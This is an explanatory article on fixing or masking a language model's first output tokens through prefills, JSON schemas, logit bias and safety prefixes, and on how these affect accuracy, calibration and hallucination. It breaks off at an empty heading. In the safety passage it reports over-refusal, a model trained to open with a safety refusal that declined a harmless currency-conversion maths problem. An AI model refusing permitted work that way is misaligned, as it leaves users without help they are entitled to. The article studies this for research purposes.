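# Constraining a language model's first output tokens: effects on accuracy, confidence, hallucination and safety

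## What it means to constrain a model's first tokens

A large language model generates text in small units called tokens, one at a time, computing each from the prompt and the tokens before it. Developers who build software on these models often fix or restrict the first tokens of the output. Some need output that other programs can read. Others want a direct answer without preamble, or want the response to a possibly dangerous request to begin with a remark about safety. Constraining the first tokens requires few resources and often no retraining. But because later tokens depend on earlier ones, the constraint can also change which fact appears later in the output, the confidence attached to it, and whether the model answers at all.

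### Generation one token at a time

A token is a word or part of a word. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) describes byte-pair encoding, the usual way of building a vocabulary of tokens. The procedure starts from single characters and repeatedly replaces the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols with a new symbol. In the paper's toy example, the string "abcababc" becomes "dcddc" when d replaces ab, then "ede" when e replaces dc. On large collections of English text, the procedure produces a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens, in which most common words are single tokens and rarer words are split into several.

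At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again for the next position. The probability that a prompt $x$ leads to a response made up of the tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$ is therefore a product with one factor for each token, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, set out. Written in full, it is

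$$P(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x) \times P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1}).$$

Each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and all the output before it. The first token, $y_1$, appears in the condition of every later factor. A model can write a correction further on, but the earlier token stays in the text and keeps influencing what follows. (Diffusion language models, which refine a whole block of text together, work differently; Baptista and colleagues treat them as an emerging alternative.)

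The effect of a fixed opening follows from the definition of conditional probability. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) gives the probability that a string $z$ follows an opening $y$ as the probability that a response begins with $y$ and then $z$, divided by the probability that it begins with $y$. Fixing the opening therefore keeps only the responses that start that way and rescales their probabilities.

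Suppose a model is asked "Which city hosted the 1900 Olympics?", and the correct answer is Paris. In this invented example, the model opens 70% of its responses by recalling the early Games (Athens in 1896, and so on), and 95% of those responses name Paris. It opens the other 30% with "The answer is", and 80% of those name Paris. Overall accuracy is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.80, or 90.5%. If a developer fixes the opening to "The answer is", accuracy drops to 80%. If the 95% and 80% were swapped, the same fix would raise accuracy from 84.5% to 95%. Fixing the opening replaces the model's average accuracy across all openings with its accuracy for one opening, which may be higher or lower.

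*Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (Cohen, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes setting a token by intervention from conditioning on its having occurred. Conditioning changes what is likely to have come before the token, while intervention does not. For the first output token of a single prompt, the two are equivalent because there is no earlier output. Across many prompts, they can differ. For example, a model might open with "The answer is" mainly on easy questions, so its observed accuracy on those questions would be a poor guide to its accuracy when a developer imposes the phrase on every question.

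### Five treatments of one question

**With no constraint**, the model may begin with "Paris", a full sentence, some history, or an admission of doubt. The commitment step, the position at which the model emits the token that begins its answer, can fall anywhere, so software that extracts the answer may misread the output. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) discusses a common shortcut that scores a multiple-choice answer by the probabilities of the first token alone. A response such as "A possible answer could be C" begins with the valid label "A" even though the answer it gives is C.

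A prefill is text placed at the start of the model's response, which the model then continues. Chat models receive a conversation with special markers showing whose turn it is, and the developer inserts the prefill right after the marker that opens the model's turn. According to Cappelletti and colleagues, the model treats this text as previously generated content. In Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a guide from the time of Claude 3.5, a single opening brace is enough to make the model skip its preamble and write JSON, a text format of named fields and values. A neutral prefill such as "The answer is" adds no information to the Olympics question, but it fixes the first three words and brings the commitment step forward to about the next token. The model can still name any city, or even continue with "not certain", but it has no room to recall the other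 Games before naming a city.

**A schema with the answer field first.** A schema lists the fields an output must have and the type of value each may hold. Software enforces it through constrained decoding, which at every step sets the probability of tokens that would break the schema to zero and rescales the rest. If the schema puts "answer" before "explanation", the model has to write the brace, the field name and the quotation mark, and then the answer. This is an answer-first format. Providers preserve the schema's order. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* produces fields in the order of the schema's keys, and Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* announced the same for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Whoever writes the schema therefore decides, perhaps without noticing, whether the explanation comes early enough to influence the answer or can only justify an answer already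 written.

The value can still be anything the schema allows. A free-text field can hold "Paris", "London" or "unknown". If the right answer is Paris, a field restricted to Athens, London and St. Louis cannot hold it, and a field restricted to city names leaves no way to answer "unknown". OpenAI's system requires every field, but a developer can allow the value "null" to stand for an empty one.

**Logit bias** makes chosen tokens more or less likely. OpenAI defines it as a number added to a token's logit before sampling, so a bias of $b$ multiplies the token's odds by $e^{b}$. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 10%, a bias of 5 multiplies the odds by about 148 and raises the probability to roughly 94%. A moderate bias therefore doesn't guarantee that a token will appear. OpenAI accepts values from −100 to 100. Because biases apply to tokens rather than words, its guide explains that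 "time" needs separate entries with and without a leading space, and that a suppressed word can return with different capitalisation or as a sequence of smaller tokens. In the form that Cohen and colleagues study, the same biases apply at every step, whatever the text so far, so a bias towards "Paris" remains just as strong when the next question is about something else. A developer who wants to affect only the first token has to switch the bias off afterwards.

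**A safety phrase at the start of the reasoning trace.** Reasoning models write a trace, which the user often does not see, before their final answer. *SAFEPATH* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) begins that trace with the eight-token phrase "Let's think about safety first". One version trains the model to emit the phrase when a prompt is harmful, and another inserts it without training. In both, the model writes the rest of the trace without constraint. The phrase is irrelevant to a question about the Olympics, and the model can still recall Athens in 1896 and arrive at Paris. The phrase fixes the topic of one sentence and delays the commitment step, whereas the neutral prefill brings that step forward.

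An answer-first schema does not always constrain the first tokens a model generates. In the experiments in *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026), models with reasoning switched on first write an unconstrained trace, and the schema applies only to the visible output, starting with the first tokens the user sees. By then, the model may have worked out the answer. Without a trace, the same schema constrains the first tokens the model generates. Two studies of "JSON output" can therefore measure different things if only one lets the model write an unconstrained trace first.

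### Requests, enforcement and supplied content

A format request is an instruction in the prompt, such as "Reply in JSON". It can shift the probability of every token but forbids none. Enforcement acts on the probabilities during generation. Discussions of structured output tend to conflate the two because developers nearly always use them together. Lee and colleagues separate them by running the same prompt with and without enforcement. They left out enforcement without a request because it produced incoherent text. OpenAI warns of a related failure in its older JSON mode, which guarantees valid JSON but no particular fields. Unless the prompt also asks for JSON, the model may emit blank space, which JSON allows, until it reaches the token limit. Comparing a free answer with an enforced JSON answer therefore usually changes both the request and the enforcement, so a drop in accuracy does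 not by itself show that enforcement was the cause.

A prefill can also supply part of the answer's content. "The answer is London" puts a false claim about the Olympics into the model's own turn, while "The answer is" makes no claim. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that models trained to follow instructions are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer coming from the user. An experiment that prefills a wrong answer tests how a model handles an error it appears to have made, not how a brace or a neutral phrase would affect it.

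The line between constraining an answer's form and supplying its content is not always sharp. A bias towards "Paris" makes that answer more likely without forcing it, and a safety phrase introduces a topic but states no fact. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) divides schema constraints into three kinds. Format constraints govern the shape of the output. Validity constraints exclude values of the wrong kind, such as letters where the answer must be an integer. Reasoning constraints restrict the steps that lead to the answer. A single JSON schema can impose all three.

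### The outcomes that studies measure

*Accuracy* is the share of questions a model answers correctly. The Olympics example is a closed-book question, which the model must answer from its training, without documents or search. Studies often mark such answers by checking for an exact match in a list of accepted answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that this method can mark a valid answer wrong if the list omits it.

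*Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A calibrated model gets 70% of answers right when it gives them with 70% confidence. Confidence may mean the probability of the answer's tokens, a percentage the model states, or hedging in its prose. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that a model can be well calibrated on one of these and badly on another. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better for both. The table shows three invented models that each answer ten questions and get six right.

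| Confidence over ten answers | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on five (four right), 0.6 on five (two right) | 0.15 | 0.225 |
| 0.6 on all ten | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1.0 on all ten | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The model that reports 0.6 every time has a perfect ECE, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish its good answers from its bad ones. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) explains that the Brier score also penalises this failure, and here the model with the worse ECE has the better Brier score. A study that reports only ECE can therefore make a constraint look beneficial when it has only made the model's confidence more uniform.

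Accuracy is not a substitute for either measure. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 200 four-option questions. A model that guessed at random and reported 25% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. The paper also emphasizes that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but this is weaker evidence, because the two models' Brier scores both round to 0.103.

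A *hallucination* is a fluent statement or field value that is false or unsupported. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* separates factuality errors, which conflict with the world, from faithfulness errors, which conflict with the supplied text or instructions. "London" would be a factuality error, and an invoice number that is not in the invoice would be a faithfulness error. OpenAI warns that its schema enforcement can produce hallucinations when the input is unrelated to the schema. Some studies count every wrong answer as a hallucination, so their hallucination measure adds little information beyond accuracy.

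*Abstention* means declining to answer, leaving a field empty or making no tool call (a request that another program do something). It can be the correct output, but most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. There is no sharp boundary between abstention and hedging, leaving out details or asking a question back, all of which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) lists as ways to signal uncertainty. A format that allows only a city name prevents the model from doing any of these.

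For safety, the *harmful compliance rate* is the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils; papers often call it the attack success rate. *Over-refusal* is the refusal of harmless requests. The two measures should be read together, because a model that refuses everything has a harmful compliance rate of zero. In an example from Jeung and colleagues, a model trained to open by saying it could not answer for safety reasons refused a maths problem about currency conversion. With "Let's think about safety first" as the opening, the model worked through the conversion and answered 1250.

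### Useless options and necessary routes

Those two openings also show why the effect of an early constraint is hard to predict. Nguyen and colleagues treat a constraint as a filter on pairs of a line of reasoning and an answer. The model is certain to fail if the filter removes every good pair, and certain to succeed if it keeps only good ones. Practical constraints keep some good pairs and some bad ones, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that their effect is indeterminate in general. With the Olympics question, an answer-first format may remove only a polite preamble, or it may remove the sentence about Athens that would have led the model to Paris.

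## What probability theory says about removing early options

A constraint that removes lines of reasoning can raise or lower accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, under a few assumptions, a constraint that acts only on the answer cannot lower accuracy. However, an early constraint can break these assumptions without anyone noticing.

### Masking and rescaling

At each step, constrained decoding masks (sets to zero) the tokens that can no longer lead to a valid output, then rescales the rest by dividing each probability by their total. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call this total the feasible mass. If $Z_t$ is the feasible mass at step $t$, an allowed token $v$ gets the new probability

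$$P_C(v \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) = \frac{P(v \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}{Z_t}.$$

Over a whole answer, masking divides the probability by one feasible mass per token:

$$P_C(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid x) = \frac{P(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid x)}{Z_1 \times Z_2 \times \cdots \times Z_T}.$$

If an answer's two tokens have probabilities 0.4 and 0.9, the model produces it 36% of the time without a mask. If the feasible mass is 0.5 at the first step and 0.95 at the second, masking raises this to 0.36 / (0.5 × 0.95), or about 76%. The feasible masses depend on the tokens already written, so two valid answers can have different divisors.

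### The no-harm theorem

Nguyen and colleagues hold the prompt and the reasoning trace fixed and consider only the answer that follows. They also assume that the constraint allows the correct answer. Without a mask, accuracy is the probability of the correct answer given that prompt and trace. With a mask, it is

$$\frac{P(\text{correct})}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the product of the feasible masses along the correct answer's path. Each feasible mass is a share of the total probability, so $Z$ is at most 1 and accuracy cannot fall. It rises if, anywhere along that path, the mask removes a token that had some chance of appearing. A model that already follows the format perfectly gains nothing.

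The formula applies when software samples tokens at random according to their probabilities. Many systems instead use greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. If greedy decoding reaches the correct answer without a mask, and the constraint allows that answer, adding the mask does not change it. At each step, the mask keeps the answer's next token and multiplies all remaining probabilities by the same factor, so that token still ranks first. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) states that, in general, sound constrained decoding does not change an output that already satisfies the grammar. A mask may turn a wrong greedy answer into another wrong answer or into the right one, but neither change lowers accuracy.

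Whether the constraint allows the correct answer depends partly on the scorer. Some models put their JSON inside a code fence, a pair of markers that set off a block of code. Suppose 60% of a model's outputs are fenced and always correct, while the other 40% start with a bare brace and are correct half the time. A schema that requires a bare brace removes the fenced outputs and leaves accuracy at 50%. Without the constraint, accuracy would have been 20% under a strict scorer that rejects code fences and 80% under a lenient one that accepts them, so the constraint appears to raise accuracy under the strict scorer and lower it under the lenient one. Nguyen and colleagues found fenced outputs in their own data and acknowledge that accepting them as correct would contradict the theorem's assumption. Their remedy is to write a schema that permits every format the scorer accepts.

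### One mask, two results

In an invented example based on the earlier question about the 1900 Olympics, the model's first token is "I" with probability 0.70, "Paris" with probability 0.18 and "Lyon" with probability 0.12. A mask that permits only city names leaves a feasible mass of 0.18 + 0.12 = 0.30, so "Paris" rises to 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.60 and "Lyon" to 0.40. The effect on accuracy depends on what the model would have written after "I".

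| What follows "I" | Right answers, no mask | Right answers, mask | Wrong cities, no mask | Wrong cities, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusable text | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Reasoning that names Paris 90% of the time and a wrong city otherwise | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.40 |

If "I" leads only to text the software cannot use, the mask more than triples accuracy, from 0.18 to 0.60. If "I" begins a sentence such as "I recall that Athens hosted the Games in 1896", the unmasked model answers "Paris" with probability 0.18 + 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.81, and the mask lowers accuracy to 0.60.

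The theorem compares answers that follow the same reasoning trace, so the fall does not refute it. The mask still allows the correct answer, "Paris", but it removes the reasoning that the unmasked model usually writes before naming a city. The theorem would apply if the model wrote its sentence about Athens first and the mask took effect only when the answer was due.

As with a fixed opening, accuracy after masking depends only on the openings the mask keeps, so masking lowers accuracy exactly when the removed openings are more accurate than the kept ones. Here the kept openings are right 60% of the time, so the mask would raise accuracy if reasoning reached Paris 50% of the time and lower it if reasoning reached Paris 70% of the time. The feasible mass affects the size of the change but not its direction.

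Accuracy and hallucinations can rise together. Suppose "I" always opens the sentence "I don't know". Removing "I" again raises accuracy from 0.18 to 0.60, but it also raises the share of answers that name the wrong city from 0.12 to 0.40. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer. If a right city is worth 1 to the user, a wrong city −2 and "I don't know" 0, the average value of an answer drops from −0.06 to −0.20. Any false claims the model adds to support a wrong city, an effect researchers call hallucination snowballing, would lower it further.

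### Valid tokens and valid outputs

In the city example, the mask removes everything invalid at the first token. Most formats are longer, and a token may be valid now but lead mostly to text that the format forbids later. Masking keeps such a token as long as some valid continuation exists, however improbable.

Suppose a model begins with opening A 90% of the time and opening B 10% of the time. Only 1% of its continuations after A are valid, while all its continuations after B are. The mask keeps both openings because each can lead to a valid output, so the model still picks A 90% of the time. After A, later masks restrict it to the 1% of continuations that are valid.

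Conditioning on a valid whole output gives a very different result. Valid outputs that begin with A have a total probability of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and those that begin with B have 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Among valid outputs, A's share is therefore 0.009 / 0.109, or about 8%. In general, exact conditioning multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the model, left unconstrained, would go on to complete a valid output. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) writes the rule as

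$$P(v \mid \text{prefix, valid output}) = P(v \mid \text{prefix}) \times \frac{h(\text{prefix}, v)}{h(\text{prefix})},$$

where $h$ is the probability of ending with a valid output from that point. Masking replaces $h(\text{prefix}, v)$ with 1 whenever a valid ending is possible at all, and then rescales.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, named the task of sampling from the exact conditional distribution and showed how far masking can depart from it. They asked Mixtral-8x7B for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. When they imposed a grammar that accepts only 00000 and the five-digit strings beginning with 1, the share ending in 1 fell to 30%. The model was about equally likely to start with either digit, but after a 0 the grammar allowed only 00000, which does not follow the prompt. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026)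 simplifies the case by supposing that the model gives all 17 valid strings the same probability. Exact conditioning then produces 00000 once in 17 outputs, while masking produces it half the time.

Rejection sampling, which generates freely and discards invalid outputs, draws from the exact distribution. In the example with A and B, it would discard about 89% of outputs, and for a strict format it may almost never find a valid one. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) presents step-by-step masking as a response to that inefficiency. Calculating $h$ directly is also impractical because it requires summing the model's probabilities over every possible continuation.

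Park and colleagues instead estimate $h$ from repeated samples. Their algorithm, ASAp, starts as ordinary masking, with $h$ set to 1 for every prefix that could still become valid. After each output, it records how much probability the masks removed and works backwards to lower its estimates for the earlier tokens. In the binary example, ASAp needs only one sample of 00000 to find that starting with 0 almost never leads to a valid output. Park and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true values, but convergence can be slow. On some of their tasks, the output distribution had barely improved after 2,000 samples.

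A more faithful distribution is not necessarily more accurate. Park and colleagues tested ASAp with the model Mistral-7B on small programming problems and a grammar-parsing task, and concluded that it had "no strong effect" on whether problems got solved. Results varied widely between problems. On one string-manipulation problem, 1,588 of ASAp's 2,000 samples were correct, against 12 with masking. On another, masking produced 363 correct samples and ASAp 69. Both outcomes are possible because exact conditioning divides the probability of every valid output by the same number, whereas masking divides each by the feasible masses on its own path. Masking therefore favours outputs whose paths lose the most probability, and sometimes the correct answer is among them. According to Lee and colleagues, this sampling bias accounts for only a minor part of the accuracy that models lose with structured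 output.

Exact conditioning would not improve the result in the second row of the city example either. Among outputs that consist only of a city name, Paris has 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.60 of the probability, the same as under the mask. The loss occurs because the format excludes reasoning, so a better sampling method for that format cannot recover it.

### Feasible mass as a measure of distortion

Reddy and colleagues offer a different explanation of why masking might harm answers. They measure how far it moves the model from its own distribution, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, under the new distribution, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old. Masking multiplies the probability of every allowed token by $1/Z_t$, so the divergence at one step is simply

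$$\log \frac{1}{Z_t}.$$

With natural logarithms, the divergence at one step is 0.1 when the feasible mass is 0.9, 1.2 when it is 0.3, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. The divergence for a whole output is the sum over its steps, averaged over the outputs that masking produces. Reddy and colleagues call this divergence a "projection tax". At each step, masking projects the model's distribution onto the allowed tokens, meaning that the rescaled distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the original of any distribution over those tokens.

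Making the smallest change at each step does not always produce the smallest change overall. In the example with A and B, masking has a divergence of 4.6 on the 90% of outputs that begin with A and zero on the rest, for an average of 4.1. Exact conditioning has a divergence of log(1/0.109), or 2.2.

Feasible mass, the total probability a model gives to the tokens a constraint allows, is often low at the start of structured output, because a model that would naturally begin with words is unlikely to produce an opening brace. Forcing the brace does not by itself change the relative probabilities of valid outputs, because it scales them all equally. If the brace has a probability of 0.001, masking multiplies the probability of every valid output by 1,000. Masking changes their relative probabilities only when the feasible mass differs between their paths.

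A forced opening can also matter because it puts the model in a context it would rarely have produced, where its answer may differ from the one it would give after ordinary prose. Reddy and colleagues illustrate this with the equation 3(2x − 1) = 81. A model that had to reply at once with a JSON object containing only the answer gave 27, the value of the bracket, instead of 14. It assigned 27 a probability of 0.46. When a freely written draft came first, the probability of 14 was close to 1. The draft raises the feasible mass of the brace by making JSON a more natural continuation, but it also contains the working, which may explain the improvement just as well.

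The formula for masked outputs in Reddy and colleagues' paper is the same as the one in Nguyen and colleagues' proof, yet one paper treats a small feasible mass as a source of harm and the other as a source of benefit. The city example shows how both can be right. Its feasible mass is 0.30 and its divergence 1.2 whatever follows "I", but accuracy rises by 42 percentage points in one case and falls by 21 in the other. The divergence measures how much the mask changed, and says nothing about whether the removed outputs were good. Reddy and colleagues themselves caution that feasible mass does not directly measure correctness. (The two teams' experiments also disagree about how much accuracy models lose to masking itself.)

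A bound that Reddy and colleagues derive has the same limitation. Masking can change the average of any score between 0 and 1 by at most the square root of half the divergence. For the city mask, this limit is about 0.78, well above either actual change, and it applies equally to gains and losses. The paper applies the bound to a score that gives every invalid output zero. Masking cannot lower the average of that score, because it never lowers the probability of a valid output. The bound is informative about losses only if the scorer also gives credit to answers outside the format, as in the second row of the table.

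### What a short output can compute

Removing the reasoning can also limit which problems a model can solve. Banerjee and colleagues prove such a limit using the theory of circuits. A circuit passes zeros and ones through layers of simple gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a certain number of its inputs are 1. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input's length. These circuits can do a lot of work in parallel, but only a fixed number of steps in sequence.

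Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have a fixed number of layers too. Earlier proofs established that a TC0 circuit can reproduce the calculation of a single output token, on the assumption that the network's numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Banerjee and colleagues extend this to constrained output in three steps:

1. If a grammar allows only finitely many outputs, there is a longest one, with some fixed number of tokens $N$.
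2. The model's whole answer therefore takes at most $N$ token calculations, and masking adds only a fixed operation to each.
3. Stacking $N$ circuits of fixed depth gives another circuit of fixed depth, so the model can solve only problems in TC0.

One problem thought to lie outside TC0 is deciding whether there is a route from one point to another on a map of one-way streets. Complexity theorists widely believe that TC0 is smaller than a class called NL. If they are right, no such model can solve this problem for maps of every size when the grammar allows only "yes" or "no". A suitable model can overcome this limit if it is allowed to write more tokens before answering, because it can use each token to record one step of a computation and continue for as many steps as the problem needs. Banerjee and colleagues show that this remains true under a grammar that allows open-ended reasoning before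 a constrained answer.

The proof covers only grammars with finitely many outputs. A JSON schema with an unrestricted text field allows infinitely many, and Banerjee and colleagues leave that case open. The limit also doesn't apply when a model produces a hidden reasoning trace before the constrained output. The positive result shows that a purpose-built model exists, but it does not establish that a trained model will use the space well.

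Banerjee and colleagues also tested nine models on maths word problems with variables in place of numbers. Masking from the first token scored between 1 point below and 5 points above free generation without reasoning. Their own method, which lets the model write freely and applies the grammar only to expressions between special markers, scored 3 to 18 points higher than masking from the start. Some of that gain came from its prompt, which also asked for reasoning. The method also scored 2 to 10 points higher than unmasked reasoning. The no-harm theorem would predict such an improvement if only the final expression were masked, but the method also constrained expressions within the reasoning, so the masked and unmasked reasoning traces were not strictly the same.

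The circuit result is only indirectly relevant to closed-book questions. It concerns problems that need more sequential steps as the input grows. Naming the host of the 1900 Olympics takes a small, fixed number of steps, and so does answering a question that chains two or three facts. A model that gets such a question wrong in an answer-first format might have done better if it could write out its reasoning first, but the circuit result does not explain why.

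## Measurements of when a factual answer is decided

For closed-book questions, the probabilities a model computes as it begins to answer provide more direct evidence, and researchers can record them without changing the output. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) recorded them for 18 models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 0.8 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Half were base models, trained only to predict text, and half were instruction-tuned versions, trained further to follow requests. Each model answered 3,000 short factual questions with greedy decoding, and the study counted every wrong answer as a hallucination.

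### Adding up the forms of one answer

Greedy decoding compares single tokens, so an answer that can start in several ways may lose to one that can start in only one. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*, using the example of "computer" and "PC", which mean the same thing but take probability from each other. For multiple-choice questions, *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that this competition cannot change the prediction if the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two options. If those two have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.30, at most 0.15 lies elsewhere, which is too little to close the gap of 0.25.

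Yeom and colleagues deal with the problem by adding up the forms. They take every accepted name for the correct answer, usually 5 to 20 per question, and write each with different capitalisation and with or without a leading space. The first token of each version goes into a set $S$, which typically ends up with 12 to 20 tokens. The probability on the correct answer at step $t$ is then

$$P_{\text{mass}}(t) = \sum_{v \in S} P(v \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

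The sum matters most at the commitment step, where the answer begins. Instruction-tuned models usually begin their replies to short questions with the answer, so Yeom and colleagues read the probabilities at the first output token.

In one example, the correct answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gives the accepted first tokens a total probability of 0.501, including 0.244 for "Saint", 0.131 for "C" and 0.115 for "St". The wrong token "Mos", the start of "Moscow", has 0.312. Greedy decoding picks "Mos" because it is more probable than any single accepted token. Random sampling would start with an accepted token about half the time.

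Computing the sum requires knowing the right answer in advance, so the sum can help explain errors but cannot detect them in a deployed system. It also counts first tokens that several answers share. "St" and "C" could begin the names of many other buildings, so some of the 0.501 may belong to wrong answers.

### Wrong answers with the right one in reach

Yeom and colleagues call a wrong answer a commitment failure if the correct answer had a probability of at least 0.2 at the commitment step. Across the nine instruction-tuned models, commitment failures made up 16% to 47% of wrong answers, and the share rose with model size in both model families. The table shows the smallest and largest model in each family.

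| Instruction-tuned model | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Commitment failures | First token wrong | First token acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8B | 8.3% | 2,751 | 453 (16%) | 81 | 372 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 36.4% | 1,908 | 777 (41%) | 114 | 663 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 14.8% | 2,559 | 401 (16%) | 84 | 317 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 44.7% | 1,659 | 780 (47%) | 170 | 610 |

The threshold of 0.2 is arbitrary, but the share still rises with model size at other thresholds. It ranges from 27% to 54% with a threshold of 0.1, and from 7% to 37% with 0.4. The largest Qwen model is from an older generation than the small ones, but the share also rises within the newer generation alone, from 16% at 0.8B to 32% at 9B.

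In Yeom and colleagues' data, larger models are more likely to answer correctly when they give the correct answer at least 0.2 probability. The 1B Llama model gave the correct answer that much probability on 804 questions and got 401 of them (50%) wrong. The 70B model did so on 2,068 questions and got 780 (38%) wrong. For Qwen, the failure rate falls from 69% to 43% as model size increases. These commitment failures make up a larger share of larger models' errors because errors where the correct answer had little probability become much rarer. This supports a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that larger models "misfire more often on what they know".

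In about 80% of commitment failures, the first token was acceptable and the error came later. In the paper's example, a model answers "Adam Levine" when the correct answer is Adam Smith. The measure counts "Adam" towards the correct answer, although the model may have been going to produce "Levine" from the start. It cannot distinguish that case from one in which the model initially favoured "Smith" and then switched.

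Yeom and colleagues also measured entropy at the second token in these cases. Entropy describes how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and it is zero when one token has all of it. In the largest instruction-tuned models, 77% to 83% of these answers still matched an accepted name after two tokens, and entropy at the second token was very low (0.05 to 0.10). The paper interprets this as early commitment to a wrong phrase, but low entropy at the second token does not show that the model had already settled on a wrong answer. For example, if a model answers "New York Jets" when the correct answer is the New York Giants, "York" is highly predictable after "New" whichever team the model will name, and the error comes only at the third token.

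The Saint Basil's pattern, with a wrong first token, accounts for only 3% to 10% of all wrong answers by instruction-tuned models. The example is unusual even among these, because in the median case, for nearly every model, the wrong token had more probability than all forms of the correct answer combined. Yeom and colleagues also tried choosing between groups of tokens with the same meaning instead of single tokens. This fixed 6% to 7% of such failures in the two largest base models and about 2% in their instruction-tuned versions.

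The paper's abstract nevertheless attributes the difference between right and wrong answers to how the model distributes its probability over the correct forms. In the 9B Qwen model, the most likely correct form had an average probability of 0.26 in failures with a wrong first token and 0.78 in correct answers. The only requirement for both groups was a probability of at least 0.2 on the correct answer. An appendix reports that the total probability of all correct forms was about 0.26 in the failures and 0.79 in the correct answers, so most of the gap comes from how much probability the model gave the correct answer, and little from how it split that probability among the forms.

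### Sharper commitment after instruction tuning

Base and instruction-tuned models differ most clearly in the probability they assign to the first token when it is wrong. In instruction-tuned models, the average rises with size, from 0.31 at 0.8B to 0.57 at 72B for Qwen and from 0.33 at 1B to 0.49 at 70B for Llama. In base models it stays near 0.30 at every size, so size alone does not explain the increase.

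Nor does instruction tuning clearly make commitment failures more common. They account for 42% of wrong answers by the 72B base model and 41% by its instruction-tuned version. For the 70B Llama models, the figures are 40% and 47%. With a threshold of 0.1, both base models have the higher share, and with 0.4 both instruction-tuned models do. (Three of the small Qwen base models have rates of 2% or less, but they usually open with a blank line, so their first token is often not the commitment step.)

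The same sharpening can make both right and wrong answers more confident. Suppose a model gives its top first token a probability of 0.40, the second 0.30 and three others 0.10 each. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one raises the top token to 0.57 and the second to 0.32, whether or not the top token is correct. Greedy decoding still picks the same token, so accuracy does not change. If top tokens with a probability of 0.40 are right 40% of the time, the original model is calibrated and the sharpened one is overconfident by 17 percentage points. Real instruction tuning also changes which token ranks first, so accuracy can rise at the same time.

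Other measurements fit this pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that, across six pairs of models, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average but also raised expected calibration error by 13.1%. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues selected questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then asked them in a slightly different setting, such as a child's request for help with a school project. With one such prompt, about 20% of a Mistral base model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. For the instruction-tuned version, about 20% of errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.9.

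In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) propose that base models tend to be well calibrated because they are trained to minimise a loss that penalises misplaced confidence. If a model gave 70% to answers that were right 60% of the time, it could reduce its loss by lowering that figure. Training that maximises a reward need not include such a penalty. To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted together. Base models that answered without reasoning were nearly always well calibrated, while instruction-tuned models were often overconfident. In one family of Mistral models, a version trained only to imitate example responses stayed fairly well calibrated, but a version trained further on preferences between responses did not. Both versions count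 as instruction-tuned, but the overconfidence seems to come mainly from the preference training.

### Uncertainty where an error begins

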